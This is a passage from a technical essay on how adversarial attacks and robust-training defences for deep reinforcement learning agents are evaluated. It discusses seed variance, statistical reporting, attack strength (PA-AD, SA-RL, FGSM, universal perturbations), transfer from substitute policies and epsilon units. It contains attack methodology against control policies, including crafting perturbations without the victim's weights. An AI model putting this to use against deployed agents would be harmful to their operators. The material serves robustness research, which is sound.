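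Hundal and colleagues did not attack the agents, so all of these comparisons measure clean return, not how much robustness varies between implementations. But if the choice of implementation can change how well an agent plays, anyone who claims that it does not affect robustness should provide evidence.

Good records make the implementation problem easier to handle. *Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2024) collects records of nearly 25,000 training runs from a dozen libraries and reference implementations, including Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL. Each record contains the full hyperparameters, the versions of all the software used, the seed and the exact command that started the run. For CleanRL, a tool prints the commands needed to repeat a run.

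Huang and colleagues demonstrated one use of this by changing how PPO estimates expected returns. They ran the modified version three times in each of 15 environments and compared the results with stored Stable-Baselines3 runs. They retrieved the original code and command so that nothing else would change. The modified version did worse on Atari and about equally well on physics tasks. A robust-training study could use the same method to build an undefended control that matches its defended policies in everything but the defense. However, the collection consists mainly of settings and measurements, so researchers who want policies to attack must retrain them. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that the libraries differ in how they evaluate agents and name their measurements.

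These records also provide a quick way to check whether a downloaded policy is typical. It is not if its clean return is far from those of stored runs with the same recipe. A policy whose return falls in the middle of that range may still respond atypically to an attack.

### The same recipe, run again

Even a perfectly documented training recipe produces different policies with different seeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls a result from a single seed "an anecdote" and lists small irregularities in how graphics processors do arithmetic as another cause of variation.

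Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah with identical settings, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed so much that a standard test gave a p-value of 0.0016, as though they came from different algorithms. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so this one split shows that five runs can mislead, but not how often they do. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

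The standard errors in the TRPO table give a rough idea of how much individual runs usually vary. Multiplied by √5, they give the standard deviation between runs, which is about 6% of the average return for OpenAI Baselines on Hopper, 16% for the inventors' code on HalfCheetah and 85% for the 2016 code on HalfCheetah. These figures are for clean return, and robustness could vary less or more.

### Is A2C more robust than PPO?

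In one of the more careful attack studies on downloaded agents, Fujimoto and colleagues tested the pretrained A2C and PPO agents from RL Baselines3 Zoo on nine Atari games: Asteroids, Beam Rider, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Q*bert, Road Runner, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Each agent played 100 games, and from the 50th game onwards they attacked its observations with the fast gradient sign method at several budgets. They repeated this with ten random seeds and averaged the results. They counted each life as an episode, so the 100 games of Q*bert appear in their plots as 400 episodes.

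For comparison, they ran the same agents with the same seeds but no attack. Because the games were deterministic, the attacked and unattacked copies behaved identically until the attack began. Any gap that opened up afterwards was due to the attack. Fujimoto and colleagues measured it with a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the before-and-after change in the unattacked group from the change in the attacked group:

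$$(A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}) = A_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{after}}$$

A and C are the average scores of the attacked and unattacked copies. The "before" terms cancel because they are equal. Few experiments outside a simulator have such an exact control.

The agents generally lost more points as the budget grew, and their scores differed clearly from normal once epsilon reached 0.5. PPO usually did as badly as A2C or worse, and did much worse in Q*bert and Space Invaders at the largest budgets. In Asteroids and Road Runner, the A2C agent's cumulative score surprisingly held steady or rose slightly under attack. Fujimoto and colleagues concluded that the zoo's A2C "is more robust than PPO against constant adversarial examples".

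A second experiment complicates that conclusion. They attacked only at random moments and used each agent's scores to forecast its next 100 episodes. PPO's forecasts were now higher than A2C's, although the 99% prediction intervals overlapped in every game but Pong, where PPO was clearly ahead. They attributed this to PPO recovering between attacks. The zoo's PPO agents also outscore its A2C agents in every Atari game without attacks, so they start from a higher level and have more points to lose under constant attack.

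Fujimoto and colleagues do not describe retraining the Atari agents, and the zoo offers only one policy for each algorithm on each game, so the ten seeds must have varied the evaluation and not the training. In Pong, for example, the same two files played under ten different random conditions. The prediction intervals likewise cover only what those two files might score in future episodes, and not what other A2C and PPO runs would score.

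Part of the confusion may come from the word "run". Fujimoto and colleagues recommend ten "seeds/runs" and cite *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) for the number. In that paper a run means training an agent afresh, so ten evaluations of one trained agent don't provide the same protection.

Their claim also broadens. They first attribute the greater robustness to the zoo's pretrained A2C agents, which their data can support. By the end of the discussion, they say that A2C agents in general tend to be more robust than PPO agents in Atari games. That conclusion requires the zoo's agents to be typical of agents trained with each algorithm. Even then, the result would compare two training recipes, because A2C is PPO with particular settings.

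Having nine games helps because each has its own pair of training runs, so a lucky A2C run in Breakout doesn't affect the result in Seaquest. If neither recipe were more robust, PPO would come out worse in at least eight of the nine games only about 2% of the time (10 chances in 512, ignoring ties), so such a result would be decent evidence about the two recipes across these games. The evidence for any single game compares only one policy from each recipe, even where the gap is large, as in Q*bert. Training ten new agents per algorithm on each game, 180 in all, and attacking them in the same way would show whether the conclusion holds.

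### How often a single run gives the wrong order

A hypothetical case shows how misleading a comparison of single training runs can be. Suppose that under some attack, policies retain on average 50% of their clean return if trained with recipe A and 60% if trained with recipe B. Individual runs are normally distributed around these averages with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A researcher trains one policy with each recipe and measures both retained fractions without error.

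The measured difference is 0.1 on average, but the randomness of both runs goes into it, so its standard deviation is 0.2 × √2, or about 0.28. The researcher gets the order wrong whenever the difference comes out negative. With n runs per recipe, the probability of this is

$$P(\text{wrong order}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.1}{0.2\sqrt{2/n}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Training runs per recipe | Chance of ranking the recipes wrongly |
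|---|---|
| 1 | 36% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 5 | 21% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 22 | 5% |

With one run each, the comparison is only moderately better than tossing a coin. Playing more episodes barely helps, because it measures the two policies more precisely but they may still be unrepresentative. Suppose the measurement is imperfect because the retained fraction varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 0.5. The chance of a wrong ranking is then 36.6% with 100 episodes per policy and 36.2% with 10,000.

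Ranking the recipes correctly is also easier than showing that the difference between them is real. With ten runs of each recipe, a conventional two-sided test at the 5% level would detect this difference only about one time in five. Raising that to four times in five would take about 63 runs of each. *How Many Random Seeds?* recommends using this kind of calculation, called a power analysis, to decide how many runs to train.

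The result depends heavily on the assumed spread. If runs varied by only 0.05, a single run of each recipe would give the wrong order about 8% of the time, and many researchers might accept that. But researchers with only one policy per algorithm can't know whether the spread is that small, because estimating it takes at least two runs of the same recipe.

### Reporting results across runs

Training dozens of agents for every game usually takes too much computing time. Agarwal and colleagues note that five runs on each of about 50 Atari games can take more than 1,000 days of GPU time, so they looked for ways to learn more from three to ten runs.

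To measure the problem, they first trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, using short training runs, and then drew small samples from the results to imitate typical papers. Published median scores were often well above or below what the algorithm should be expected to score, and at least one published ranking was probably the wrong way round. Medians remained quite uncertain even with 50 runs.

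One of their remedies is the interquartile mean. It pools the normalised scores from all runs and games, discards the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the rest. Suppose four runs on each of two games retain these fractions of their clean returns:

- first game: 0.10, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65;
- second game: 0.50, 0.58, 0.62 and 1.40.

The ordinary mean is 0.625, and the outlier of 1.40 raises it a lot. The interquartile mean drops the two lowest values (0.10 and 0.50) and the two highest (0.65 and 1.40) and averages the other four, which gives about 0.59. It is less sensitive to outliers than the mean and varies less from sample to sample than the median.

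Another remedy is to report an interval instead of a single number, using a stratified bootstrap. For each game, a program draws at random from the researcher's training runs, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has as many as it started with. It then computes the interquartile mean of all the resampled runs together. The program repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. "Stratified" means that the program resamples each game separately, so every game keeps its weight.

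Agarwal and colleagues found that these intervals were reliable with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. With one run per game, as in the zoo, every resample is identical and the interval has no width. Resampling episodes or evaluation seeds would produce an interval with some width, but it would describe the particular saved policies, not the training procedure that produced them.

The method also relies heavily on combining results from many games. Agarwal and colleagues consider the bootstrap less useful for a single game with few runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) still recommends it as the default for most comparisons, but notes that it generally needs more data to give a tight interval. Student's t interval can be the better choice when the scores are suitably distributed.

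Fixing the seeds in advance doesn't solve the problem. Some researchers have proposed that everyone use the same list, which would make experiments easier to repeat. But Agarwal and colleagues object that this doesn't show how an algorithm would perform with other seeds, and that the chosen seeds might favour some algorithms over others.

The interquartile mean discards the worst quarter of the results, which is a bigger drawback when measuring robustness than when comparing average skill. In the example above, it leaves out the run that kept only 10% of its return, which anyone thinking of relying on the defence would want to know about. A performance profile, which Agarwal and colleagues also recommend, keeps that information by plotting the share of runs above each possible score, so a reader can see that one run in eight fell below 0.5. A study of a defence should report the profile alongside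 any average.

### When one policy is enough

A researcher who tested a single downloaded agent doesn't need other training runs if the claim is only about that agent. A company that plans to deploy one particular agent, for example, needs to know how that agent behaves, and would learn little from an average across other training runs. It should instead test the agent over more episodes and against stronger attacks.

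The reply works as long as the claim is that narrow, as Fujimoto and colleagues' statement about the zoo's own A2C agents is. But hardly any readers care about the zoo's Pong agent except as an example of A2C or PPO, and it is a sample of only one for judging either algorithm.

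## Comparing attacks on the same frozen policy

A single downloaded policy represents its training algorithm poorly, but it is useful for comparing attacks. If two attacks are run against the same weights in the same set-up, the policy's fragility can't explain why one does more damage. The difference may still come from the conditions each attack was given, which include more than epsilon and the norm.

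Attacks on the same frozen policy can differ in how many steps they alter. An attack that alters every observation has hundreds of chances per episode. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes strategically timed attacks that alter only the observations at key decisions. Attacks also differ in the knowledge, computation and training they require. FGSM needs the victim's weights and one backward pass per observation. A learned attacker may not need the weights, but it may need millions of frames of training against the victim.

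The number of episodes matters too. One Seaquest agent that appears below averaged 10,650 points, with a standard deviation of 2,716 between episodes. The standard error of such an average would be about 860 points with 10 episodes and about 86 with 1,000.

Attacks can be compared even if they use different amounts of access or computing time, and a new attack is often interesting because it needs less. But researchers have to report these differences, or readers will attribute damage to the method when it came from extra access or computing time.

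### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, describe an attacker as a function h that replaces each state s with a perturbed one, h(s), no further than epsilon away. Let H be the set of all such functions for a given epsilon, and V(π, h) the average return of the frozen policy π under attacker h. The worst-case return is then

$$W_\epsilon(\pi) = \min_{h \in H_\epsilon} V(\pi, h) \;\le\; V(\pi, h_1) \quad \text{for every } h_1 \in H_\epsilon$$

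The inequality follows from the definition of a minimum, and it means that an attack gives only an upper bound on a policy's worst-case return. Suppose a policy earns 1,000 points normally and 900 under some attack. Its worst-case return is at most 900 and could be zero. If a second attack reduces the return to 300, the bound drops to 300 and the first result no longer matters. A weak attack therefore makes a policy look robust, and no number of failed attacks can prove that it is. This is why premise 3 requires an attack near the worst case.

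The set H includes attackers that intervene only occasionally, because leaving an observation unchanged is always within the budget. It also includes attackers that work without the weights and those that add the same pattern to every frame. None of these can lower the return more than the best unrestricted attacker. Raising the budget epsilon only adds attackers to H, so it can't raise the worst-case return.

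Researchers can use both facts to check their attacks with no extra work. If a more restricted attack does more damage than a less restricted one, the less restricted one was not close to the worst case. An attack that does less damage with a larger budget was also not close to the worst case at that larger budget, provided the difference exceeds the noise between episodes.

### The 2017 experiment

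Huang and colleagues made the first systematic comparison. They trained five policies from different initial weights with each of DQN, TRPO and A3C on each of four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders). All the policies used the same small network architecture and received pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. For each combination of game and algorithm, they attacked up to three of the best policies using FGSM at several budgets under each of the three norms, and averaged each result over ten episodes.

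In many cases, a maximum-norm attack with an epsilon of 0.001 cut the return by half or more. A perturbation of that size is about a quarter of one grey level, so rounding to 8 bits would remove it.

At equal epsilon, the L1 attack did the most damage, by changing a few pixels a lot. In one Pong frame, it added a fake ball below the real one. The result is partly due to how Huang and colleagues scaled the budgets. The L1 budget allows every perturbation that the Euclidean budget allows, which in turn allows every perturbation that the maximum-norm budget allows. The best L1 attack is therefore at least as strong as the best maximum-norm attack against any policy.

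DQN policies were more fragile than the others, especially under the maximum norm in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The agreement across three games is some evidence that the algorithm matters, but the difference may have other causes. Each combination had only one to three victim policies, the code for the three algorithms came from separate sources, and DQN always took its top action while the other two sampled.

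### Transfer and public weights

Huang and colleagues also tested their two kinds of black-box attacker, which compute the perturbation on a substitute policy. The substitute was trained with either the victim's training algorithm or a different one, and they tried every available pairing of substitute and victim.

The attack worked best with the victim's own weights, less well with a substitute policy trained by the same algorithm, and least well with one trained by a different algorithm. In most games, a substitute trained by a different algorithm still lowered the return significantly, particularly at larger budgets. Under the L1 norm, it was nearly as damaging as the victim's own weights for most combinations of game and algorithm.

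According to *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025), Korkmaz (2023) found directions in Atari observations that do not depend on the policy under attack and that harm even agents trained to resist attacks.

Because attacks transfer between policies, keeping weights private is a weak protection for anyone who trains with a public recipe. Suppose a company trains its agent with published code and settings but keeps the weights private. An attacker can train a substitute with the same recipe and a different seed, the condition under which attacks transferred best, or download one from a policy zoo. Neither requires querying the company's agent. If the company fine-tuned its agent from public weights, those weights would presumably be an even closer substitute, although Huang and colleagues did not test that case.

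Anyone can download the weights of the zoo policies, so a researcher who tests a "black-box" attack on them is choosing to withhold the weights from the attacker. Such a test can measure properties of the attack, such as how much damage it can do without the weights, but it provides little evidence of how safe the policy is.

### Attacks that look one step ahead

The simplest attacks after FGSM also treat each observation separately, but they aim at different targets. Sun and colleagues ran them side by side:

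- **Random noise** moves each pixel up or down by epsilon at random, and serves as a control.
- **MinBest** lowers the probability of the action that the victim prefers. FGSM as Huang and colleagues used it belongs here. A variant by Korkmaz takes ten smaller steps with momentum, meaning that each step partly continues the previous one.
- **MinQ**, from Pattanaik and colleagues (2018), pushes the victim towards the action with the lowest Q-value. It needs a Q-network, which A2C agents lack.
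- **MaxDiff**, from Zhang and colleagues (2020), makes the victim's action probabilities as different as possible from the original ones, in any direction.

All of these methods can miss the strongest attack, even with perfect optimisation, because they ignore what happens next. For example, suppose a deterministic robot is at a junction. Going right ends safely and earns 6 points. Going left leads to a narrow bridge, where continuing across earns 10 points and stepping sideways earns 0. The robot normally goes left and crosses the bridge.

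If an attacker can flip either decision, the strongest attack keeps the robot's choice at the junction and flips its choice on the bridge, which gives the robot a return of 0. MinBest flips the first decision, at the junction, so the robot turns right, never reaches the bridge and gets a return of 6. MinQ does the same because the right-hand path has the lower Q-value at the junction. Sun and colleagues use small constructed examples like this to prove that none of these attacks is guaranteed to find the worst case.

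### Attackers that learn

An attacker can use reinforcement learning to plan ahead. Because the victim is frozen, the attacker can treat the victim and the game as one environment. The attacker's action is the perturbation, and its reward is the negative of the victim's reward. Sun and colleagues call this method SA-RL and credit it to Zhang and colleagues (2021). A perfect solution to this learning problem would be the worst-case attack.

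On Atari, however, the attacker must choose 28,224 numbers at every step, while the victim chooses among at most 18 actions. Sun and colleagues' own attack, PA-AD (policy adversarial actor-director), avoids that search by splitting the job in two. A director learns which way to push the victim. An actor, which does no learning and is unrelated to the actor in actor-critic methods, calculates the perturbation. Against a deterministic victim, each step runs as follows:

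1. The director observes the true state s and names a target action, â.
2. The actor uses the victim's weights to look for the perturbed state within the budget that most favours the target over its closest rival:

$$\tilde{s} = \arg\max_{\|s'-s\| \le \epsilon} \Big[\pi(\hat{a} \mid s') - \max_{a \ne \hat{a}} \pi(a \mid s')\Big]$$

3. The victim acts on the perturbed state and earns a reward r.
4. The director receives −r and updates itself with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

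For the robot, the director would learn to output "left" at the junction and "sideways" on the bridge. If the victim samples its actions, the director instead outputs one number per action to indicate which probabilities to raise and which to lower, and the actor shifts the probabilities as far in that direction as the budget allows.

In theory, separating the choice of direction from the perturbation that carries it out does not weaken the attack. A perturbation affects the game only through the victim's action probabilities. If an attacker shifts those probabilities at one state in a fixed direction, the return rises steadily or falls steadily, so stopping partway never helps. Sun and colleagues prove that at least one of the strongest attacks always pushes as far as possible, so the attacker only has to learn the direction.

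This guarantee applies to the learning problem, not to any particular training run. A director may learn a mediocre strategy, and in Sun and colleagues' experiments the actor approximated its solution with a single FGSM step. A PA-AD score is still only an upper bound on the worst-case return.

### Results on the same victims

Sun and colleagues tested all of these attacks on 13 Atari policies under the maximum norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and 1,000 episodes per result. The table gives the average returns for seven of the policies.

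| Victim | Epsilon | No attack | Random | MinBest | MinBest + momentum | MinQ | MaxDiff | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −10 | −14 | 14 | 15 | 20 | −21 |
| DQN, Road Runner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 17,012 | 15,823 | 5,765 | 36,074 | 43,615 | 0 |
| DQN, Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 22 | 34 | 9 |
| DQN, Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 3,820 | 2,337 | 6,468 | 5,718 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
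| A2C, Pong | 0.0005 | 20 | 20 | −4 | −11 | n/a | 18 | 20 | −13 |
| A2C, Breakout | 0.0005 | 356 | 355 | 86 | 74 | n/a | 304 | 353 | 44 |
| A2C, Seaquest | 0.005 | 1,752 | 1,752 | 356 | 179 | n/a | 46 | 1,752 | 4 |

PA-AD produced the lowest average return on all 13 victims, although its 33-point lead over MinBest with momentum on the Seaquest DQN is within the noise. The Road Runner agent is the clearest example of a weak attack making a policy look robust. With the same weights and epsilon, it kept 97% of its clean return under random noise but none of it under PA-AD.

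The relative strength of the one-step attacks varies by game. MinQ was far stronger than MinBest in Road Runner but far weaker in Pong, and MaxDiff was weak in Breakout but nearly as strong as PA-AD against the Seaquest A2C agent. A researcher who uses only one of these attacks is therefore partly measuring how well it suits the game.

SA-RL would find the worst-case attack if it learned perfectly, but it did about as badly as random noise. It trained for as many steps as PA-AD but did not learn a useful attack from images. It did much better with fewer inputs. Sun and colleagues also attacked PPO policies for simulated robots, whose observations contain between 11 and 111 numbers, for 50 episodes each. Robust SARSA in the next table is a form of MinQ that first learns a steadier Q-function for the victim.

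| Victim | Inputs | Epsilon | No attack | Random | MaxDiff | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

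The Hopper policy retains 66%, 45%, 25%, 20% or 5% of its clean return, depending only on the attack. On HalfCheetah, SA-RL was a stronger attack than PA-AD, so PA-AD did not reach the worst case, at least on that task.

### How hard the attacker tried

The Atari comparison holds the weights, epsilon, norm and number of episodes fixed, but not the effort each attack takes. MinBest takes one gradient step per observation and the other one-step attacks take ten. None of these attacks needs training. For the DQN victims, the learned attackers trained for 5 million frames, almost as many as the 6 million used to train the victims.

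On the robots, Sun and colleagues trained 50 PA-AD attackers with different settings and reported the strongest. This is the right way to bound the worst case, because each of the 50 is a legitimate attacker and the lowest return gives the tightest bound. But picking the lowest of 50 noisy averages slightly exaggerates the damage. If the 50 Hopper attackers had all been equally strong, the reported one would look about 43 points stronger than it was, far less than PA-AD's 476-point lead over SA-RL.

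Unequal tuning is a more serious problem for ranking attack methods. Sun and colleagues tried 216 combinations of settings for each learned attacker on Walker. Only one SA-RL combination reduced the return to between 1,000 and 2,000 points, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500, about where it is without an attack. With PA-AD, about a tenth of the combinations reduced the return to between 500 and 1,000, and another tenth to between 1,000 and 2,000.

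A researcher who tries ten of the 216 combinations at random has about a 5% chance of including the good one for SA-RL, and about an 89% chance of including at least one of the effective ones for PA-AD. Most researchers who tested Walker with a lightly tuned SA-RL attacker would therefore report that the policy is robust, and they could truthfully say that their attack is optimal in theory. Researchers should state how many attackers they trained and how they chose among them.

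### Attacks in real time

Some attackers don't have time for long calculations during play. Atari games run at 60 frames a second, which leaves about 16 milliseconds per frame once the victim has computed its own action. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021) compared attack times with this limit. FGSM took 1.3 milliseconds against a Pong DQN. An earlier attack that averages gradients over many states took 5.3 seconds and would have to freeze the game.

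FGSM is fast enough, but using it to attack the victim's whole input requires access to the victim's memory as well as its camera. The victim acts on a stack of four frames, and three of them are already in memory when the newest arrives, so the attacker must rewrite those stored frames.

Tekgul and colleagues avoided this by preparing a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on almost any frame. They recorded one episode and kept the states in which the choice of action mattered most. They then adjusted the pattern until it changed the victim's action in 95% of those states. For the Pong DQN, this took 36 seconds, or 138 seconds for a stricter version that adds the same pattern to all four frames. Adding the finished pattern during play takes 0.027 milliseconds.

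They tested these attacks on DQN, PPO and A2C agents in Pong, Breakout and Freeway, over ten games each. FGSM was the strongest overall. Of their two patterns, the one that was faster to prepare still cut every agent's return by more than half once epsilon reached 0.004. At 0.01, all the attacks destroyed the performance of every agent except the PPO agent in Freeway. Researchers can't rank the attacks at that budget because they all reduce the score to its minimum. They need to test several budgets, including some small enough for the attacks' effects to differ.

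Their results also fail both checks. A Freeway DQN scored 2.1 points under the universal pattern at an epsilon of 0.01, 0.1 points at 0.02 and 2.2 points at 0.05, so raising epsilon from 0.02 to 0.05 weakened the attack. On a walking robot, when epsilon was 0.12 or more, one fixed pattern did more damage than a new FGSM perturbation computed at every step. The FGSM attacker could have used the same fixed pattern, so FGSM was not near the worst case there.

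Tekgul and colleagues downloaded their Walker agent from Zhang and colleagues, as Sun and colleagues did, so the two papers' attacks can be compared on the same robot task. The attacks Tekgul and colleagues tested, which targeted the critic's estimates, needed an epsilon of about 0.2 to fool the policy effectively. Sun and colleagues' attack, PA-AD, removed 82% of the return at an epsilon of 0.05. If both groups used the same undefended agent, the fourfold gap in the apparent threshold comes mostly from the attacks.

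### Counting interventions instead of pixels

In *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) proposed limiting how often the attacker intervenes rather than the size of the perturbation. Their attacker is a DQN that decides at each step whether to interfere. If it does, the victim takes the action with the lowest Q-value. Each intervention subtracts one point from the attacker's reward, and at the end of the episode the attacker receives the difference between the maximum score and the victim's score. Resilience is the smallest number of interventions that causes the greatest possible loss, and robustness is the greatest loss that a fixed number of interventions can cause.

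They tested this on a pole-balancing task with a maximum score of 500, using one policy per algorithm. Causing near-total failure took an average of 7.0 interventions for DQN, 7.7 for PPO and 8.7 for A2C. With only five interventions allowed, scores fell by about 463 points for DQN, 268 for PPO and 224 for A2C. As with epsilon, the policies differed clearly only when the budget was tight.

Behzadan and Hsu describe their intervention count as a loose lower bound on resilience, but it could err in either direction. The count may be too low because their attacker can force any action with certainty, which no real attacker with a small perturbation budget can rely on. The attacker may also have failed to learn the best strategy, which would make the count too high. The count is most useful for comparing policies whose attackers were trained in the same way.

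Most of the interventions came at the start of the episode. Behzadan and Hsu contrast this with an earlier assumption that attacks work best near the end. The task may explain the early timing, because balancing earns one point per step and an early fall loses nearly all the points. A game that gives its rewards at the end could favour late attacks.

### The units of epsilon

Published budgets for image attacks span several orders of magnitude, partly because some authors use pixel values from 0 to 1 and others use 0 to 255. Converting the budgets to grey levels makes them comparable.

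| Experiment | Epsilon as reported | Pixel scale | Grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, Pong DQN | 0.0002 | 0 to 1 | 0.05 |
| Huang and colleagues, return halved in many cases | 0.001 | 0 to 1 | 0.26 |
| Tekgul and colleagues, nearly all Atari agents at the floor | 0.01 | 0 to 1 | 2.6 |
| Tekgul and colleagues, image classifier | 10 | 0 to 255 | 10 |

The largest reported epsilon is 50,000 times the smallest, but when converted to the same scale, the budgets differ by a factor of about 200. The last two rows come from the same paper, which reports one epsilon as 0.01 and the other as 10 on a different scale. After conversion, these differ by a factor of about four.

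An epsilon can be almost meaningless without the pixel scale. In the zoo comparison by Fujimoto and colleagues, scores clearly departed from normal at an epsilon of 0.5. The agents would be extremely robust if pixel values run from 0 to 1, since 0.5 is then half the range from black to white, but about as fragile as other researchers' agents if values run from 0 to 255, where 0.5 is half a grey level.

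With very small budgets, results also depend on whether the attacker perturbs the observation before or after it is rounded to 8 bits. Eleven of Sun and colleagues' 13 Atari budgets are below half a grey level, so rounding after the attack would erase those perturbations and make even PA-AD appear harmless. Two laboratories could thus run the same attack on the same policy at the same epsilon and get completely different results.

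Epsilon values under different norms aren't directly comparable. Moving all 28,224 inputs by 0.001 produces a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.168, so an epsilon of 0.001 is a far smaller budget under the Euclidean norm than under the maximum norm. Mohan and colleagues' software uses the maximum norm for policies with discrete actions and the Euclidean norm for those with continuous actions, so its results for the two kinds of policy at the same epsilon don't come from equally strong attackers.

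### Which attacks now serve as the standard

SA-RL and PA-AD are still the closest thing to a standard for strong observation attacks. Papers from 2025, including *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* and *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, describe them as the main advance over one-step methods.

He, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose a newer attack in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*. They train a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, on recordings of earlier attacks. The transformer uses past observations, actions and perturbations to produce the next perturbation in a single pass. It can learn from mediocre recordings because it is also given an estimate of how much each recorded perturbation helped. He and colleagues report that their attack outperforms the existing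 reward-based attack by about 3% under a Euclidean budget.

An improvement of 3% is small compared with the differences that tuning alone produced on Walker. In theory, memory should also add little, because an attacker that observes the full game state and faces a frozen victim can do as well using only the current state as it can using the full history. Memory can still help when four frames don't capture the full state, or when it makes a good attack easier to learn.

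The shared tools do not yet include the learned attacks. Mohan and colleagues' library, released in June 2026, includes FGSM and two other gradient attacks. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the FGSM step while staying within the budget, and a saliency attack alters only the few most influential inputs. By default, PGD takes ten steps of a tenth of epsilon each, so an input reaches the edge of the budget only if every step moves it in the same direction. Users can add other attacks, including PA-AD, but the built-in ones only simulate attackers that choose each perturbation without regard to later steps.

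## Comparing defences that change the policy or its input

Researchers can test different attacks on the same frozen victim policy, but robust training produces a new policy, so two defences that rely on it can't be compared on the same one. If a defended policy keeps more of its return under attack than an undefended one, the defence may be the reason, but so may a lucky seed, longer training or a weaker attack. Researchers can still share the training recipe, the training budget, the undefended control and the set of attacks.

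The amount of training alone can change the result. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) compares several ways of making PPO robust. On the simulated Walker robot, a policy trained with the RADIAL method scored 5,251 without an attack and 3,320 under SA-RL, the learned attack. When Liang and colleagues limited RADIAL to two million training steps, the same number their own method used, the scores fell to 2,143 and 1,078. The longer run shows how robust RADIAL's policies eventually become, while the shorter run shows how robust they are after a fixed amount of experience.

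The choice of control matters just as much. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) attacked undefended DQN and A3C agents in the Atari game Bank Heist with a budget of one grey level. The DQN agent's return fell from 1,326 to 30, while the A3C agent's fell only from 1,109 to 1,103. A researcher who compared a defended A3C agent with an undefended DQN agent would therefore credit the defence with robustness that A3C had without it. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that the A3C network's pooling layers, which the DQN lacks, absorb small changes to the image, and that A3C's noisier training also helps.

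Inference-time defences avoid both problems, because the control is the same frozen policy without the defence. Oikarinen and colleagues describe one, by Lütjens and colleagues, that computes a lower limit on each action's Q-value under any permitted perturbation and picks the action with the highest limit.

### Training a policy to keep its action

Attacking a model during training to make it robust works reasonably well for image classifiers, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) found in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* that it mostly fails in reinforcement learning. A Pong DQN attacked on half its training frames averaged only 10 points without an attack and still lost every point under one. On the Hopper robot, the same approach reduced PPO's attack-free return from 3,168 to 174. An agent that plays badly also gathers poor experience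 to learn from. A common remedy, according to *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022), is to train the agent normally first and add the perturbations afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues started instead from their state-adversarial Markov decision process, in which the attacker replaces each true state s with an observation ν(s) from a permitted set B(s).

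Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a game that has three states and two actions. One action is correct in the first state and the other is correct in the remaining two, and each correct choice earns one point. With a discount factor of 0.99, the optimal policy scores 100 without an attacker. An attacker that can show any state in place of any other can make that policy choose wrongly every time and score 0. A policy that ignores what it observes and picks either action with equal probability scores 50 on average, with or without the attacker. The best policy under attack may therefore have to be random, and the paper proves that sometimes no single policy is best in every state.

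They also prove a limit on how much the strongest attacker can take from a policy π:

$$\max_s \big[V_\pi(s) - \tilde V_\pi(s)\big] \;\le\; \alpha \, \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s), \pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big)$$

V is the policy's value without an attack and Ṽ is its value under the strongest one. D_TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference in probability that the attacker can produce for any set of actions. The constant α is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest reward, which comes to 19,802 in the three-state game. No policy in that game can lose more than 100, so the limit is informative only if the attacker can shift the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point. It is mainly useful as a reason to train policies whose actions barely change within B(s).

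For a DQN, Zhang and colleagues do this by adding a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\sum_s \max\Big\{\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \max_{a \ne a^*} Q(\hat s, a) - Q(\hat s, a^*),\; -c\Big\}$$

Here a* is the action the network prefers in the true state and c is a small positive constant. In the earlier example with four inputs, the attacker turned a lead of 0.02 for action A into a deficit of 0.01, so the penalty for that state would be 0.01. Training lowers the penalty until A stays ahead by at least c under the worst permitted perturbation. For PPO, the penalty measures how far the attacker can move the whole distribution over actions.

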